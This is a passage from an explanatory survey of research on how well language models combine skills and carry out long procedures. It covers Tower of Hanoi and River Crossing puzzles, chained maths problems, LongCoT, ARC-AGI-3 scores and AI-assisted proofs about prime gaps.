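| He and colleagues | sequences and trees | longer ones | clear gain, falling with length |
| Xu and colleagues | two-part problems | three-part problems | 69.4%, against 40.3% |
| Park and colleagues | expressions with 3–4 numbers | a family of structures left out | learned |

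Models generally learned to combine skills when their training included combinations. Kong and colleagues' study of reinforcement learning also supports this, as do Ramesh and colleagues' supervised experiments, in which practice on single operations was not enough. The exception in the table is the model that practised chains of three to five parts and learned nothing, but this result fits the pattern if the chains were too hard for the model to start learning. A model has to be able to solve the combinations at least occasionally when training begins.

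How far the learning extends depends on how the test differs from those combinations. Adding another link to a chain is the easiest change, but Yuan and colleagues' model still failed on most of these problems. Models could also rearrange familiar operations into structures that training had left out, though they had more trouble combining separate branches. He and colleagues' sequence-trained model improved only modestly on tasks that also needed unfamiliar skills, such as handling points in several dimensions.

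OMEGA's problems differ most from those in the table's successful runs, and they differ in both respects. The training had no combinations, and the test required the model to work out for itself how two ideas fit together. Nobody has yet separated these two causes. Training a model on merged problems from some of OMEGA's pairings and testing it on the others would separate them, and would show whether practice at merging ideas carries over to ideas the model has never merged.

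## Long problems and new problems for current reasoning models

A reasoning model can write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, so it should have room to follow a procedure for many more steps than the models of 2022 could. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), using puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* soon covered the dispute over what this meant.

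### Four puzzles that grow

- In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks has to move from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, with no disk ever on top of a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers at opposite ends of a row have to change places. They can slide into the one empty space or jump over a single checker of the other colour, but never move back.
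- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- Blocks World is the same puzzle as Blocksworld, except that the prompt asks for the shortest plan.

Shojaee and colleagues compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with their ordinary counterparts on puzzles of increasing size. They collected 25 answers at each size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and checked every move with a simulator. The ordinary models did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored about zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks.

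The reasoning models also wrote less as they approached that point, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help with the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. The first mistake also came at erratic points. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. In River Crossing with three pairs, which needs only 11 crossings, it made about four correctly before going wrong. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

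### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote. Lawsen argued that the experiment had confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. Some models had stopped on purpose, including one that wrote that the pattern continues but "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

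Output length can't explain the collapse by itself, though. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the full solution for twelve disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit, and eight disks take only about 2,600. In a revised comment, Lawsen accepts that accuracy collapsed well before the limit and suggests that models misjudge how much they can write. Shojaee and colleagues answer this well by showing that the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 with eight disks and within the first 100 moves with ten. A model that gave up early to save space would leave an unfinished list rather than make an illegal move near the start.

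Lawsen was right that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. The original experiment included such puzzles and gave the models zero on them. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped these puzzles, along with the Tower of Hanoi above twelve disks. They point out that most models were already failing at three pairs, where a solution exists. Lawsen also noticed that the models were told to find the shortest plan in Blocks World, which is much harder than finding a longer one that works, though the simulator accepted any valid plan.

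Lawsen's comment reports an experiment in which several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to write a program that prints the 32,767-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

A correct program for the Tower of Hanoi shows that a model can state a procedure that holds for any number of disks, but not that it worked the procedure out, since the puzzle is a stock example in programming textbooks. If a model already knows the algorithm, supplying it in the prompt can't help much, and the failure must lie in carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with Checker Jumping because its algorithm is less familiar, and found no gain there either. That result also points to execution, since the prompt contained the method whether or not the model already knew it.

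### Why execution fails

Each move seems to get harder as the number of disks grows, much as each join got harder on long last-letter lists. If models typically go wrong at about move 40 with eight disks, the risk of a slip is roughly 2.5% per move. At that rate, Claude would have solved fewer than half of the five-disk puzzles, but its accuracy on those was nearly perfect.

Random token sampling does not explain the collapse. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, it still collapsed at eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. With ordinary sampling, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

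To find out why models fail on long problems, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages. Each prompt gave the current position and asked for only the next few moves, so no single answer was long. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. This is further evidence against output limits as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out accumulated errors, because the model still had to get all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle right. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

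Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, went further and removed the need for the model to keep track of the disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 made one move at a time by calling a program, which blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. Both models' performance collapsed at a smaller puzzle size than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they got caught in loops. With eight disks, a model that returned to an earlier position repeated its previous move there about 40% of the time.

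This may be the sceptics' best evidence. A model that writes the entire solution can continue a sequence it has often seen, whereas a model that is shown a position has to work out the next move. Su and colleagues draw much the same conclusion. But they ran each test only once, and the models playing move by move were the ordinary versions, without extended reasoning. Choosing the right move takes several steps of thought, because one has to start with the largest disk and work down to find where each smaller stack has to go.

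A long solution to a River Crossing puzzle isn't necessarily hard to find. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable puzzles and found that it reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. One pair can ferry the others over, one pair at a time, so that every actor always travels with the right agent. This takes 197 crossings, nearly as many as the moves needed for eight disks in Tower of Hanoi, but the solver only has to remember which pair comes next. The model had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work and no simple pattern repeats.

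Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argues that the difficulty is built into the architecture. On a test of tracking rearrangements, models with tools scored 76% to 94%, and models that relied on written steps scored 17% to 42%. Across twelve models, accuracy without tools fell below 50% after 19 to 31 steps. In Yiu's error model, mistakes become more likely with depth, which fits the Tower of Hanoi results. The claim of a ceiling is less secure, because it rests on modelling assumptions and on a fine-tuning run that gained less than three points, and other ways of training might work better. Some of Gemini 3 Pro's Blocksworld plans are also hundreds of actions long, which makes a fixed limit of about 30 steps for every task hard to believe.

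### Chains of problems that models can solve

Puzzles like these repeat one operation. *R-HORIZON* (2025), by a group including researchers at the Chinese company Meituan, instead links different problems that a model can mostly solve separately. As in Xu and colleagues' linked problems, each problem after the first contains a number that depends on the previous answer. A chain counts as correct only if every answer is right.

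The table compares some of the scores, in per cent, with those expected from single-problem accuracy if linking problems added no difficulty. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, and MATH500 is a set of somewhat easier competition problems.

| Model | Problems | One problem | Chain length | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2025 | 87.3 | 5 | 51 | 24.6 |
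| Qwen3-235B | AIME 2025 | 92.3 | 5 | 67 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | AIME 2024 | 93.7 | 5 | 72 | 69.2 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 93.6 | 16 | 35 | 0 |

Most of the models fell far short of the prediction. Qwen3-235B nearly met it on the 2024 competition but not on the 2025 one, although its accuracy on single problems was almost the same in both years. Memorisation might explain the difference. Shojaee and colleagues had already suspected that the 2024 problems were in models' training data, because models did worse on the 2025 competition although people did better. A model that has partly memorised an answer needs less reasoning to reach it, so it has less to keep track of over five problems.

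As the chains of problems grew longer, models made many more errors within individual problems, but errors in passing a number from one problem to the next stayed fairly rare. They often stopped after answering only some of the problems. When they checked their work, they tended to check the current problem and miss mistakes in earlier ones.

Training removed much of the shortfall. The group applied reinforcement learning to R1-Qwen-7B, a small distilled model, using different kinds of training data, and then tested it on MATH500.

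| Practice | One problem | Chain of eight, predicted | Chain of eight, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6 | 59 | 11.8 |
| Single problems | 95.6 | 70 | 8.4 |
| Chains of two | 95.4 | 69 | 21.4 |
| Chains of four | 94.6 | 64 | 50.6 |

Training on single problems made the model slightly better at single problems but no better at chains. Training on chains of four problems more than quadrupled its score on chains of eight and hardly changed its score on single problems. Training on Xu and colleagues' linked mathematics problems had a similar effect. The weakness on this kind of chain therefore came largely from what the model had been trained on, and the same network could overcome much of it with different training.

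*LongCoT* is a harder test of the same sort, with 2,500 expert-written problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each question is short, but solving it takes many interdependent steps that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Frontier models can handle each step on its own. When the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 scored 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%.

Such scores could come from occasional slips as well as from a complete failure to generalise. A model that got 97.7% of steps right would correctly finish only about 9.8% of chains with 100 dependent steps.

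The *LongCoT* score is also for old models. Epoch AI dates Gemini 3 Pro to November 2025 and the Pro version of GPT-5.2 to December 2025, and much stronger models have followed. At least one part of the task has become easier for models since then. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra, a later model, scored 96.3% on retrieving items from texts of about half a million to a million tokens, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a model must also use an earlier result correctly after finding it, so this retrieval score can't replace a new score on *LongCoT*.

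Reasoning models also get worse at deduction as it gets deeper. In *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim gave eight reasoning models logic problems in the programming language Prolog that needed up to 22 levels of inference. All eight eventually did no better than chance, most of them beyond ten levels. The hardest problems were also up to 62,000 tokens long, so the models had to find the relevant facts in a lot of text as well as chain them.

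Newer models lose much less accuracy when a test gives credit for each step. In *Toward Skill-Native LLMs*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) built tasks of two to ten steps, where each step needs a different skill from the one before, such as a calculation followed by a schedule that depends on it. They compared accuracy on these steps with accuracy on questions that use one skill throughout, averaged over five subjects.

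| Model | One skill | Mixed skills |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7 | 76.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8 | 68.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.9 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.4 | 15.8 |

The three strongest models lost about four to five points, and the weakest lost ten or more. Models typically erred by repeating the previous step's skill and form of answer after the task had changed. Scores fell most on planning, where GPT-5.5 dropped from 58.2% to 44.5%.

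How a test counts mistakes greatly affects its results. If GPT-5.5 had to get five steps in a row right, it would succeed about 15% of the time at its mixed-skill accuracy and 20% at its single-skill accuracy. Most failures in such a chain would come from ordinary errors within steps, and only a few from the need to combine skills.

### Games without instructions

Unlike all these tests, ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, doesn't include instructions. The system plays small turn-based games with several levels and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all the games and frontier models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

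The scores then rose fast. OpenAI lists 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

That perfect score came from a test set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, the same model scored 70.3%. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% there, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The gap of about 30 points for one set of weights shows that these scores measure a model and its set-up together. But the adapted set-up doesn't seem to contain the solutions. OpenAI says it changed two general settings for Astra's run, neither aimed at this test. If so, the set-up is closer to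 the Python session that Zhang and colleagues gave their model than to the grammar prompts that Drozdov and colleagues wrote for CFQ.

ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that models can find a combination of steps nobody has shown them. They get no exemplars explaining a game, and nobody splits it into parts for them. ARC Prize also keeps the test games out of general circulation, so a model is very unlikely to have memorised solutions to them. However, developers have been able to study the format in public demonstration games since the launch, and the steep rise in scores may be partly due to practice on games of this type. Only the particular set of rules in each test game is still new. A game with a few levels is also weak evidence of whether a model could apply one of those rules a thousand times in a row.

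### Proofs that nobody had written

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. For more than ten years, the best result of its kind was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186. The other result, on unusually large gaps, improves a term that had stood for more than 80 years. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared in November 2026. The hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero and has far-reaching consequences for the primes.

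Unlike the answer to a SCAN command, a new proof can't have been in the training data. These results are therefore strong evidence against the view that a model only repeats whole solutions it has seen before.

Even if the new proofs combine techniques mathematicians already had, as most human proofs do, that is still compositional generalisation. A sceptic who makes this weaker objection no longer denies that models combine techniques and is disputing how they do it, which a finished proof can't settle.

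However, we can learn almost nothing about chain-of-thought or least-to-most prompting from these results. The models had been extensively trained in reasoning, and nobody produced the proofs by showing a model two solved examples. Saying that a model "helped" also leaves open how the work was divided between the model, its tools and the mathematicians who chose the problem, and we can't tell from a proof alone who came up with the plan.

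A proof also does not show that a model is reliable. Failed attempts matter unusually little in mathematics, because one correct proof is enough and people or programs can check it. A model with a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts. On a test like SCAN, where every command counts and the model gets one try at each, the same success rate would give a score of 1%.
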